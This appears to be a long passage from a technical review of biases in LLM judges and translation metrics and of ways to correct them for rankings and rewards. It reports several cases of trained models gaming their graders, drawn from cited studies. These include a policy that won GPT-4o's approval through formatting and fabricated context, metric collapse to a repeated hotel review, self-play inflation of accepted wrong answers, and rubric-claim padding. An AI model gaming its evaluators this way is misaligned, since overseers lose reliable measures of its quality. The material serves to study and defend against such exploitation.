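The 1.2-point bonus for headed sections is invented, but researchers have recorded comparable biases in real judges, both in rankings and after someone optimized answers for the judge's scores. The evidence is best for machine translation, because every year people rate many of the systems that the automatic metrics score. It is weaker for formatting, where it comes from a single training run, and for answer length, where the main studies date from 2023 and 2024.

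### Formatting: an exploit in one of sixteen runs

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident in a larger project that used GRPO to train four base models on four mixtures of rewards, for a total of 16 runs. For one of the rewards, GPT-4o compared the policy's answers to questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with the correct answers, and the policy earned a point for each answer GPT-4o accepted. GPT-4o also graded the models on 150 short factual questions from SimpleQA, which no run trained on.

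Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal throughout. In the remaining one, the small model Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA alone. GPT-4o accepted about 5% of its SimpleQA answers for about 400 steps, then about 95% a few hundred steps later. By then the answers had gained headings, bullet points, bold type and sections labelled "Key context". The long flat stretch and sudden rise would fit a style that starts out rare, because training pushes only weakly towards a feature while few answers have it.

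To test whether style alone could raise a score, Su used a variant of the paired-version test. Su told GPT-4o to reformat several models' answers without changing the answers themselves, and then had it grade them again. Su repeated this with a second reformatter, which the post calls "GPT-5 (o3)". The table shows the share of SimpleQA answers that GPT-4o accepted and the share that contained the reference answer or its main words.

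| Version of Qwen3-4B | As written | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 | Contains the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| Trained on mixed rewards | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on mathematics only | 3.3% | 14.7% | – | – |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-4o's reformatting raised the first three models by 12.0, 12.0 and 11.3 points and kept them in the same order. Out of 150 questions, they had 8, 7 and 5 accepted answers before reformatting and 26, 25 and 22 after it. The standard error is about 1.8 points for a score of 5.3% before reformatting and 3.1 points for a score of 17.3% after it. Each is larger than the gaps between neighbouring models at that stage, so the unchanged order could easily be luck. With GPT-5 as the reformatter, the mixed-reward model overtook the untrained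 one by 33 accepted answers to 30, but that could also be luck. Separating models this close would take thousands of questions.

The 12-point rise is too large to be luck, since its standard error is between 2.7 and 3.8 points, depending on how many answers GPT-4o accepted before reformatting and rejected afterwards. But bias may not explain the whole rise. A model that reformats an answer may also correct it, and GPT-4o probably knows some answers that a small model gets wrong. The larger gains with GPT-5 would fit this explanation. Su does not report how many reformatted answers contained the reference answer, which would have settled whether corrections contributed to the rise.

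For the model trained on HotpotQA only, the evidence of bias is stronger. GPT-4o accepted 47 of its answers, but only about 7 of those contained the reference answer. (In the post's summary, 6.7% is the share of accepted answers that contained it, but in the results table it is the share of all answers, 10 of 150.) Twelve of the untrained model's answers contained the reference answer, so training made no measurable difference to the model's knowledge. When GPT-4o graded the same answers five times, it accepted 33.1% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The errors were therefore systematic, and GPT-4o made them even though its prompt included the correct answer.

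Formatting can explain only part of the exploit. When GPT-4o reformatted HotpotQA answers, the untrained model's score rose by 7.3 points and the mixed-reward model's by 12.7. The exploiting model used headings in 59% of its HotpotQA answers, against at most 22% in the other runs. Even if headings added 12.7 points to each answer that used them, they would raise the model's overall score by only 7.5 points, but it scored 26.7 points higher than the untrained model. Its answers were also much longer, and 55% had a "Key context" section, which Su describes as fabricated. A test that only adds headings would not measure the effect of inventing facts to support a wrong answer.

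Su argues that the model already wrote in the style GPT-4o scores highest, because reformatting lowered the model's score in three of four tests. In the fourth, reformatting by GPT-4o raised the model's SimpleQA score by 10 points, almost as much as for the other models, so the model was not yet getting the full benefit of the bias.

The size of the exploit is also unclear. The training curve reaches about 95% on SimpleQA, but the table of results at the end of training lists 31.3%. Sampling error at 31.3% is 3.8 points, too small to account for the 64-point gap, which the post does not explain. It is also unclear how often such an exploit would happen. The only evidence is a single blog post, in which it appeared in one of the 12 runs trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. The other four of the 16 runs used only a mathematics reward. The behaviour did not recur after Su changed the judge's prompt.

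### Length on the AlpacaEval leaderboard

AlpacaEval is a leaderboard that started in 2023. A version of GPT-4 compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's result is its win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of answer length by asking six models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

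| Model | Concise | No instruction | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

If all six models follow the same instruction, their order hardly changes. Only GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, which start 0.1 points apart, trade places when all six give more detail. But if Claude alone gives more detail, it moves from fourth place to second, with 24.4% to Mixtral's 18.3%. Some of the extra detail may be useful to readers, so the change may not all be bias.

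Despite this weakness, AlpacaEval's raw win rates ranked models much as human voters did. For the 38 models that were also on Chatbot Arena, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. Dubois and colleagues then corrected the win rates for length. They fitted a model in which the log-odds of beating the baseline are a sum of three terms:

log-odds of a win = model's strength + effect of the length difference + difficulty of the instruction

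The length term levels off, so the first hundred extra words count for more than the next hundred. Setting it to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

The length correction raised AlpacaEval's correlation with the human ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models, the improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The effect on individual models was much larger. GPT-4 from June 2023, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places on the full leaderboard of more than 120 models. Claude 3 Opus had trailed a version of Mistral tuned with a reward model called PairRM, 29.0% to 34.9%, but led it 40.4% to 30.0% after the correction. The models that lost the most were open models that had gone through preference training. Dubois and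 colleagues consider this consistent with such models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias, though they did not test how each model came to write long answers.

The correction uses no paired versions, so it has the problem that Xu and colleagues identified. If a model writes more on questions it knows well, the fit may treat real quality as a length bonus. Dubois and colleagues constructed an extreme case by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, as expected when most answers are useless. The fit attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Adding a penalty that keeps the length term small reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

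Even without such tricks, the corrected score depends somewhat on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled win rate of one Llama 3 model varied from 23% to 29%, depending on the answer length requested in the instructions.

### Length in early preference training

Researchers had already noticed that models trained on human preferences wrote longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method older than GRPO, using reward models trained on three datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to general questions, Stack contains votes on technical answers, and RLCD contains machine-generated preferences between conversational replies.

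To separate the effect of length from other changes, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so almost all of the gain came from writing longer answers.

| Dataset | Average length before training | Average length after | Share of reward gain at equal length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
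|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The last two columns show how often LLM judges preferred a trained model's answers to those of the starting model. For the length-only reward, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on answer length and is highest at a target length. The resulting models did about as well as those trained on the learned rewards. With 500 test prompts, the standard error is about 2 points, so the differences between the two columns are within sampling error.

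A preference for longer answers among the LLM judges doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the model trained for length averaged only 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but won just 48% of comparisons. Training for length must therefore have changed something else that influenced the judges' choices. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it learned to be more descriptive instead.

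Tripling the KL penalty did not solve the problem. It shortened the WebGPT answers to 120 tokens but left the other two models' answers about as long as before. On WebGPT and RLCD, more than 80% of the remaining gain in reward came from length. This agrees with the earlier calculation for headings.

Sorting answers by length can't separate the effect of length from the effect of what tends to come with it, such as another fact or a worked example. Human raters did not compare the trained models, so the study doesn't show how much the longer answers were worth to readers. These reward models also had no record of ranking models well. The one for WebGPT picked the preferred answer in only 61.5% of test pairs, where guessing would get 50%. AlpacaEval shows that a judge with a length bias can rank models well, and Singhal and colleagues show that training can exploit a length bias, but the two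 results come from different judges.

Both are also dated. The trained models had 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, and AlpacaEval's judge is a GPT-4 version from the same year. Yue and Vance's 2026 runs confirm that training still exploits a length bias when the grader has one. But Soumik's judges differed even in whether they favored longer or shorter answers, so the 2023 figures can't predict how a current judge would affect answer length in training.

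### COMET and wrong numbers

Many machine translation researchers have replaced BLEU with neural metrics such as COMET and BLEURT, which are trained on human ratings of translations. Both compare a translation with a human reference translation, and COMET also uses the source sentence. Their scores agree with human ratings better than BLEU scores do.

A metric can also be used to choose translations, as in minimum Bayes risk decoding, which is best-of-n selection with the metric as the judge. A translation model samples many candidates for one sentence. The metric scores each candidate using the other candidates in place of a human reference, and the candidate with the highest average score becomes the translation.

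Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this method to look for flaws in COMET. They sampled 100 translations of each test sentence, from English to German and from German to English. For a sentence about a musician who left his band in 1970, COMET picked a translation with the year 1980. After removing false alarms by hand, they found errors in 4.4% of numbers when BLEU chose the translation, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with a 2021 version. COMET's choices also contained more misspelled or wrong names.

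To confirm the cause, Amrhein and Sennrich altered one word or number at a time in ordinary machine translations and scored the results against human references. An altered number lowered the score from the 2020 version of COMET by 0.07 on average, an altered name by 0.12 and an altered common noun by 0.36. COMET therefore penalized wrong numbers about a fifth as much as wrong nouns. A test that checks only which translation scores higher could easily miss this. In an earlier evaluation they cite, COMET usually scored a correct translation higher than one with swapped numbers.

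The flaw does little harm in rankings because the systems rarely get numbers wrong, so a metric that is too lenient about them gives no system much of an advantage. Translation systems commonly use beam search, which looks for the most probable translation. In this study, beam search got more numbers and names right than any of the methods that selected translations with a metric. Amrhein and Sennrich warn that number errors may be more common in unfamiliar subject areas and in languages with little training data, where the same leniency could affect a ranking.

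They also tried to repair COMET by retraining it with about 61,000 more examples that contained wrong numbers or names and had lower scores. The best version penalized such errors more than the original did but still let through more of them than BLEU. Yet on a standard test of how well metrics rank translation systems, the retrained versions' correlations with human ratings stayed within 0.006 of the original's on average, so a developer who checked only system rankings could not have told the retrained versions from the original.

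Selecting with a neural metric does not necessarily make translations worse overall. Amrhein and Sennrich cite a study by Freitag and colleagues in which human raters preferred translations selected with BLEURT to those from beam search. A selection method can improve fluency and meaning in most sentences but get more numbers wrong, which may be acceptable for a travel guide but not for a prescription.

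### BLEURT and the hotel review

Training can find flaws that selection among a few candidates would miss. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained small translation models on six metrics in turn. The method, minimum risk training, generates 12 candidate translations of a sentence and makes those with high scores more likely.

Training an English–German model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, but its BLEU score fell to zero and its COMET score became strongly negative. The model had learned to translate many different sentences as the same German hotel review, which praises the hotel's location and helpful staff. It returned this text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a version with one letter capitalized differently for another 386, which together make up 36% of the test. BLEURT scores fall mostly between 0 and 1, and the review gets 0.83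 when the reference is "May the sunshine always be with you" and 0.87 when it is "123".

Yan and colleagues found many similar hotel reviews in the data they used to train the translation model, which made such sentences easy for it to produce. They suspect that BLEURT's training data, which came partly from similar sources, made the metric score these sentences too highly. BLEURT also failed as a reward for translation from English into Chinese, but when the researchers used it to train models to translate into English, most other metrics held steady or improved. Whether a metric is safe to optimize may therefore depend on the target language.

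BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to a text, failed in every language pair. One German–English model trained on it answered at least 278 test sentences with the word "Mallorca!" over and over. Training on COMET caused no such collapse. In English–German, COMET's score rose by 13% while BLEU fell by 15%, which might only mean that the model chose different words with the same meaning. As Yan and colleagues point out, stable training doesn't prove that a metric is sound, because the other metrics may share its flaws. A BLEU drop of this size also wouldn't show whether the model had started getting more numbers wrong.

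### Metric interference

Developers usually avoid evaluating a model with the metric they optimized and use another one instead. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) show that this is not enough if the two metrics are similar. They call it metric interference when the same metric, or a related one, both shapes a model's output and evaluates it.

The translation model Tower-v2 7B sampled 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence, and different metrics were used to choose the best. The table compares the results with greedy decoding, where the model takes the most probable next token at each step, without using a metric. chrF measures overlap in short sequences of characters.

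| Method of choosing | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

Selecting translations by COMET or BLEURT raises the selecting metric's own score by more than a point and lowers chrF by about 4. Pombal and colleagues note that in ordinary comparisons, a lead of more than one COMET point means that people prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time. After selection by COMET, the same lead is weaker evidence of human preference, because some of it comes from COMET's errors. Other neural metrics, including MetricX, also scored both sets of selected translations higher than the greedy ones. These gains could be real, or the metrics could share a bias with COMET and BLEURT.

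LLM judges behave the same way. When Prometheus 2, an open model built for judging, chose among translations from Chinese into English, the average rating it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but their COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and their chrF score from 49.80 to 46.99.

In 2024, interference affected a public ranking in the annual competition between translation systems run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). A version of Tower-v2 that used COMET to select its output came first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking, but human raters did not put it first in all of them. The automatic ranking averaged MetricX and CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference translation, and did not use COMET itself.

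Pombal and colleagues checked which metrics placed this system most accurately, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement with the human ranking. COMET scored 0.828, while MetricX and a newer relative of COMET scored 0.822 and 0.820, so replacing the optimized metric with one of the others would not have helped. The remedy Pombal and colleagues propose uses the scores of several other metrics to predict what COMET would have scored without interference. It matched COMET's 0.828 over all systems and scored 0.685 among the strongest ones, where COMET scored 0.678. Such small gains suggest that the damage is hard to undo without human ratings.

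### The 2025 translation ranking

The organizers of the 2025 WMT competition ranked translation systems for most languages by combining two LLM judges with three trained metrics, hoping that the five would have different weaknesses (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). They also warned that some teams had optimized their systems for these metrics, and that some had used the LLM judges' grading method directly as a reward.

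*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) later reported the human results. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, had come first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower than the best systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall and ranked ahead of the other models in 14 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the strongest of the smaller open systems, so the metrics had exaggerated the quality of a good system.

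The individual scores hinted at the problem. For English–Czech, all three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT clearly above Gemini, while both LLM judges scored Gemini higher, by 2.1 points out of 100 with GPT-4.1 and by 0.1 with Command A. Averaging the five scores hid this disagreement. A lower place in the human ranking does not prove that a team optimized its system for the metrics, since a metric can overrate a system for other reasons. But when trained metrics and LLM judges disagree about the leading system, it is worth paying for human ratings before announcing a winner.

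Selection and training also depend on comparing single translations, which takes a different ability from ranking systems. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large LLMs performed strongly at ranking whole systems, but metrics that used a reference translation did better on single segments.

### How nearly shared each bias was

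In Su's formatting test, the three models that had not exploited the judge gained almost the same amount on SimpleQA, between 11.3 and 12.0 points. The SimpleQA sample had 150 questions, so the true gains could differ by several points. On HotpotQA, one of two models gained 5.4 points more than the other. All the models were versions of one small model and probably wrote in similar styles, so the result is weak evidence about a leaderboard with models from many developers.

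The length bias on AlpacaEval affected models much less evenly. Among the 15 leading models, the wordiest wrote almost two and a half times as much as the briefest, and correcting for length moved some models many places. The uncorrected ranking still agreed with human voters, probably because the 38 models differed so much in quality. The same bias could decide the order of closely matched models.

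The translation metrics' bias barely affected the scores of ordinary systems. Few of their translations had wrong numbers, and none of these systems would translate a third of its sentences as a hotel review. When every model's feature share is close to zero, so are the shared bias and the differential bias, however large the slope. Counting features in the output of existing systems can't reveal such a bias. Amrhein and Sennrich found theirs by using the metric to select from a hundred samples and reading the selected translations, and a team can do the same with a judge before training on it.

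## Choosing a correction that fits the use

A leaderboard needs a correction that removes the differences in bias between models, while a reward needs one that lowers the within-prompt slope. The table shows four corrections applied to the running example with model D, which uses headed sections in 90% of its answers. C's true lead over D is 0.4 points.

| Correction | C's judged lead over D | Bonus for headings within a prompt |
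|---|---|---|
| None | −0.344 | 1.2 |
| Subtract the shared bias, 0.54, from every score | −0.344 | 1.2 |
| Subtract each model's own average bias | +0.400 | 1.2 |
| Subtract 0.9 from every answer with headings | +0.214 | 0.3 |
| Remove headings before judging | +0.400 | 0 |

Subtracting each model's average bias fully corrects the ranking but does not correct a reward, because it subtracts the same amount from the score of every answer the policy gives. Lowering the slope helps with both uses, but it usually takes more work because it requires changing the judge or processing every answer.

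### Corrections for a ranking

The most dependable method is to have experts score a sample of each model's answers. The judge's average score minus the experts' average on that sample estimates the judge's bias for that model, without anyone having to identify which feature causes it. In the running example, labelling 100 answers per model would give a standard error of about 0.065 points for the difference in bias between C and D, assuming the experts make no errors. That is small enough to detect a difference of 0.744. Detecting a difference of 0.05 between two models like A and B would take about 1,000 labels per model.

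Regression takes much less compute because it reuses the existing verdicts. Katoch and colleagues add terms for position, length and own-family preference to the Bradley–Terry fit, which extends the idea behind length-controlled win rates. On MT-Bench, the corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.80, meaning that one pair of models in ten was in a different order. Katoch and colleagues checked their method against a known true order only in simulations, so it's unclear which of the two MT-Bench rankings is better.

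Excluding judges from the same family as a compared model removes own-family preference and nothing else. The remaining judges may still overrate headings.

### Why centring the rewards does nothing

Subtracting each prompt's average reward does not remove the bias, because it leaves the differences between answers unchanged. GRPO already does this subtraction, and in the earlier group of four it still reinforced the answer with headings most.

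Making the judge as lenient on average as the answer key doesn't repair a reward either. When Yue and Vance changed a grader's verdicts by hand on twelve training answers about the capitals of former states, the trained model's refusal rate on such questions rose from 5% to 90%, even when the grader accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did. Training with an unedited judge that rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers produced a model that refused 98% of new questions of this kind. The model's overall accuracy and abstention rate did not reveal the problem.

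### Lowering the slope

A script can delete markdown symbols before the judge sees the answer, with very little computation. The judge then reads the same text whether or not the policy used them. This doesn't work for length, because a script can't shorten an answer without removing content, and a policy may still earn reward from traces of the style that the script leaves behind. Training also loses any signal about the feature's real effect. If headings lower quality for readers by 0.2 points, a policy trained this way keeps its feature share of 30%, while training on true quality at λ = 0.5 would lower it to 22%.

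Another method is to average the judge's scores over several versions of an answer. Suppose the judge scores the original and three plain paraphrases. An answer with headings gets the bonus on only one of the four scores, so the slope falls from 1.2 to 0.3. Scoring the same text four times would reduce only the noise. The method needs three rewrites and four judge calls per answer, or 4,096 judge calls per step with 128 prompts and eight answers to each. A rewriter that corrects mistakes would also hide differences in quality that the policy should learn from.

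Subtracting an estimated bonus takes only one judge call per answer, but it also requires a paired-version test beforehand and a program that detects the feature. It works poorly if the bonus varies. Suppose the judge adds 0.6 points for headings in short answers and 1.8 in long ones. Subtracting the average of 1.2 leaves a penalty of 0.6 in short answers and a bonus of 0.6 in long ones, so the policy learns to use headings in long answers. The policy may also switch to a substitute that the program doesn't detect, such as a line in bold type.

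The last method changes the judge itself by training it on pairs that differ only in the feature. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, call such pairs ties and label each version the winner half the time. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A reward model trained on pairs uses the same kind of loss, so ties should affect it similarly. If m is the difference between the scores of the two versions, the average loss on a tie is

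−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)], where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m)

The loss is lowest at m = 0. Its gradient with respect to m is ½ tanh(m/2), which is 0.27 for a difference of 1.2 and 0.07 for a difference of 0.3. Training on ties therefore corrects a large bias strongly but the small bias that remains only weakly. Someone has to write the ties, and each one adds to the computation needed for training. Moya and colleagues reduce this computation by keeping only the ties with the largest score differences, which in their experiments worked about as well as a larger random selection. They also prove that a single tie can make the bias worse, and that adding ordinary preference data from the same source doesn't remove it.

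Zhou and colleagues trained judges by adding the misleading feature to the worse answer in each pair. This reduced the biases they measured and largely preserved the judges' general accuracy. But if a feature appears mainly in the worse answers, a judge can learn to mark it down wherever it occurs. Ties avoid this because each version wins equally often.

### The running example with a slope of 0.3

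In the earlier training calculation, adding headings lowered an answer's value to readers by 0.2 points but raised its score by 1.0. With the slope cut to 0.3, they raise the score by only 0.1. At λ = 0.5, the KL-penalized optimum then multiplies the odds of headings by e^0.2, or 1.22, instead of 7.4.

| Reward | Feature share after training | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with a slope of 1.2 | 76% | +0.09 |
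| Judge with a slope of 0.3 | 34% | +0.17 |
| True quality | 22% | +0.20 |

The last column is based on the same assumption as before, that content quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The correction recovers most of the lost improvement and lowers the judge's estimate of the improvement from 0.64 points to 0.18, which is nearly right.

In the group of four answers, answer 4, the one with headings, now scores 6.2 instead of 7.1, so answer 1 gets the largest advantage, as it should. But answer 4 still scores slightly above the group's mean of 6.175, although it is the worst of the four.

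A smaller slope also doesn't guarantee a safe result under weaker penalties. At λ = 0.1 the feature share rises to 54%, and without a penalty it still goes to 100%. To stop training from adding headings altogether, the slope would have to fall to 0.2, where the bonus no longer exceeds the harm.

### Training on a corrected reward

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, tried several strengths of correction in training. Their judge was a critic, a network that learns during reinforcement learning to predict whether an answer to a maths problem will be correct. They froze the critic and used its predictions as the reward for a model with 4 billion parameters. The critic was biased against longer answers. Among answers to the same problem that were all correct or all incorrect, length and score had a correlation of −0.43.

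To estimate the bias, Li and colleagues sorted answers into ten length ranges. They measured how the average score changed with length, treating right and wrong answers separately so that the correction would not remove the real link between length and correctness. They then trained four models, subtracting none, part or all of the estimated effect. The table gives each model's accuracy on AIME 2026, a 30-problem competition on which the starting model scored 21.2%.

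| Correction strength | Change in answer length | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The strength is the size of the correction as a percentage of the score gap between right and wrong answers. The full estimated correction has a strength of 56%. Without a correction, the model shortened its answers. With the full correction, it lengthened them until 97% reached the length limit. All four runs lost accuracy after their peak, and three ended less accurate than the starting model. These are single runs of different lengths, so the accuracies are rough, but the change from shorter to longer answers is clear.

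One possible reason is that a single length curve can't fit every answer. After a similar correction, length still correlated negatively with score among right answers (−0.26) and positively among wrong answers (+0.22). The policy could also move away from the answers Li and colleagues used to estimate the curve.

Their final method applies a correction and then turns the score into a yes/no reward, so an answer above the threshold gains nothing from a higher score. This kept answer length within 13% of its starting value for over 300 steps. With a threshold but no correction, answers became 20% shorter in 100 steps. Still, by step 300 the share of answers the final method rewarded was about 5 percentage points higher than the share that were correct, up from at most 1 point at the start. Across four tests, the trained model averaged 41.1%, compared with 40.0% before this training and 41.8%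 for a model trained with an answer checker.

Two other trials report better results from correcting for length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO lengthened the average answer of Qwen3-8B from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the rewards to counter the length bias kept the average at 1,178 tokens, and the score on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Longer answers can't explain that rise, but it could come from other features that the benchmark's LLM judge favors.

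*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) corrects the reward model before training a policy on it. The uncorrected model's scores correlated with length at 0.53, though some of that correlation may reflect real quality. Policies trained with PPO on the corrected models did not lose reasoning ability or knowledge on the benchmarks tested. Both trials deal only with length, so they don't show whether the policies learned to exploit something else.

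### A panel keeps what its members share

Averaging the scores of several judges also averages their slopes, so their biases cancel only if they point in opposite directions. In Soumik's tests, the five judges' preferences on answer length differed in direction and averaged +0.18, so a panel would be less biased than most of its members. Their preferences for markdown were all positive and averaged 0.53, so GPT-4o alone, at 0.10, would be a better choice than the panel.

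Judges also share errors that have no obvious connection with style. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 92 errors that one judge made on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical answers. Three other LLM judges repeated the error in 55.8% of their verdicts on the same items, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

Training makes this problem worse because it searches for errors that the judge accepts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a separate study from Zhou and colleagues', demonstrated this with self-play, training a model on its own verdicts. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each school maths problem and judged them without seeing the correct solution. DPO then made the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones. Zhou told the model to answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low and left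 room for convincing errors.

After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers to the 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, but true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%, and its Youden's J fell from 0.31 to 0.06. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the acceptance rate stayed flat and accuracy rose by 3 points, so rewarding the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter on average, which rules out a simple length bias.

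Zhou then gave the trained model's wrong answers to a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, which accepted an answer only if all three judges did. The panel accepted 65% of them on average over three runs and 55% in the run with the lowest rate. In that run, Llama on its own accepted 57%, so the other two judges added almost no protection. If the three judges had made independent errors, the panel would have accepted 47%.

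Using the panel's verdict as the reward did not help. The share of the policy's wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. The policy had evidently learned to make errors that judges in general accept.

### Making the judge answer first

A judge that solves the problem itself can compare its answer with the policy's. Zhou tried two prompts, both of which included the policy's answer. The first told the judge to solve the problem before scoring, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The second required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two and to accept only a match, and the rate fell to 1.2%.

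A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate. Here the judge's error rate was about 7%, but its false acceptance rate with the first prompt was 71.9%. This suggests that the first prompt left the judge strongly influenced by the answer it was reading.

The figures of 71.9% and 1.2% come from regrading answers to 128 problems. For training, Zhou used a stricter version that hides the policy's answer from the judge. The reward then accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which prevented the exploit, but the model's accuracy at maths hardly changed.

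The setting favoured this method. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the policy, which had to answer without reasoning, got only a fifth of them right. When the policy was allowed to reason, its accuracy was 84% before self-play, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy reached only 9 points. The gap can never exceed the policy's error rate, since acceptance can't exceed 100%. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, three of five runs showed the inflation. The method also needs a short answer that a program can match, so it can't correct a heading bonus in a travel blog post.

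Requiring a judge to write its own solution before scoring may do more harm than good if the judge can't solve the problem. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write Python programs and repeatedly kept those with the highest combined score from visible tests and a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. In two runs on a task about merging intervals, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored well but failed hidden tests. None did when the judge had to write its own solution first. On a task about parsing durations, the judge's own solution was wrong, and requiring it raised the number of such programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75.

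Gozel recommends having the judge solve the tasks beforehand and checking its solutions, which cost about 15 pence for Opus. The test is useful, but three attempts per task are too few. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so its success there may have depended on a lucky first solution.

### Changing the judge's instructions

A new prompt is the easiest correction to try. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy trained on rubric scores increasingly added claims that its answers met the rubric, even when the requested derivation was missing. A revised prompt barred credit for such claims and required the judge to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. When the judge regraded the answers with this prompt, their mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Some of the drop may come from stricter grading of honest answers, and a policy trained with the new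 prompt might learn to write text that merely looks like support.

Teams often first try rewriting the judge's prompt, as Su did in *When the Judge Gets Played*. After the formatting exploit, Su replaced a long grading prompt full of examples with a five-line prompt asking whether the answer was semantically equivalent to the correct one. The exploit did not recur in many further training runs, but the new prompt may not be the reason. Su also lowered the judge's temperature from 0.5 to 0 and its output limit from 10 tokens to 4, and used the new judge for both training and evaluation. The exploit had also been rare to begin with. If it occurs in one run out of twelve, there is about an 18% chance that it would not appear in any of 20 further runs with the old prompt. Comparing the prompts would require training the same model on the same data several times with each.

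### When the feature is partly real quality

All these corrections can go too far if readers benefit from the feature. Suppose headings are worth 0.3 points to readers and the judge gives them 1.2, so 0.9 of that is bias. The table shows the share of answers with headings after training at λ = 0.5, starting from 30%, for different amounts subtracted from those answers' scores.

| Amount subtracted | Credit left for headings | Feature share after training |
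|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.2 | 83% |
| 0.9 | +0.3 | 44% |
| 1.2 | 0 | 30% |
| 1.5 | −0.3 | 19% |

Subtracting 0.9 gives the same result as training on true quality. Subtracting the judge's whole preference removes the reward for adding useful headings, and subtracting 1.5 trains the policy to avoid them. Subtracting too much affects a ranking less. For models B and C, whose feature shares differ by 4 percentage points, subtracting 1.5 instead of 0.9 changes the gap between their scores by only 0.024 points.

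The risk is greatest when the estimate of bias comes from ordinary comparisons, which can't separate it from quality. Paired versions of the same response avoid that problem, but they measure the judge's whole preference, including any part that readers share.

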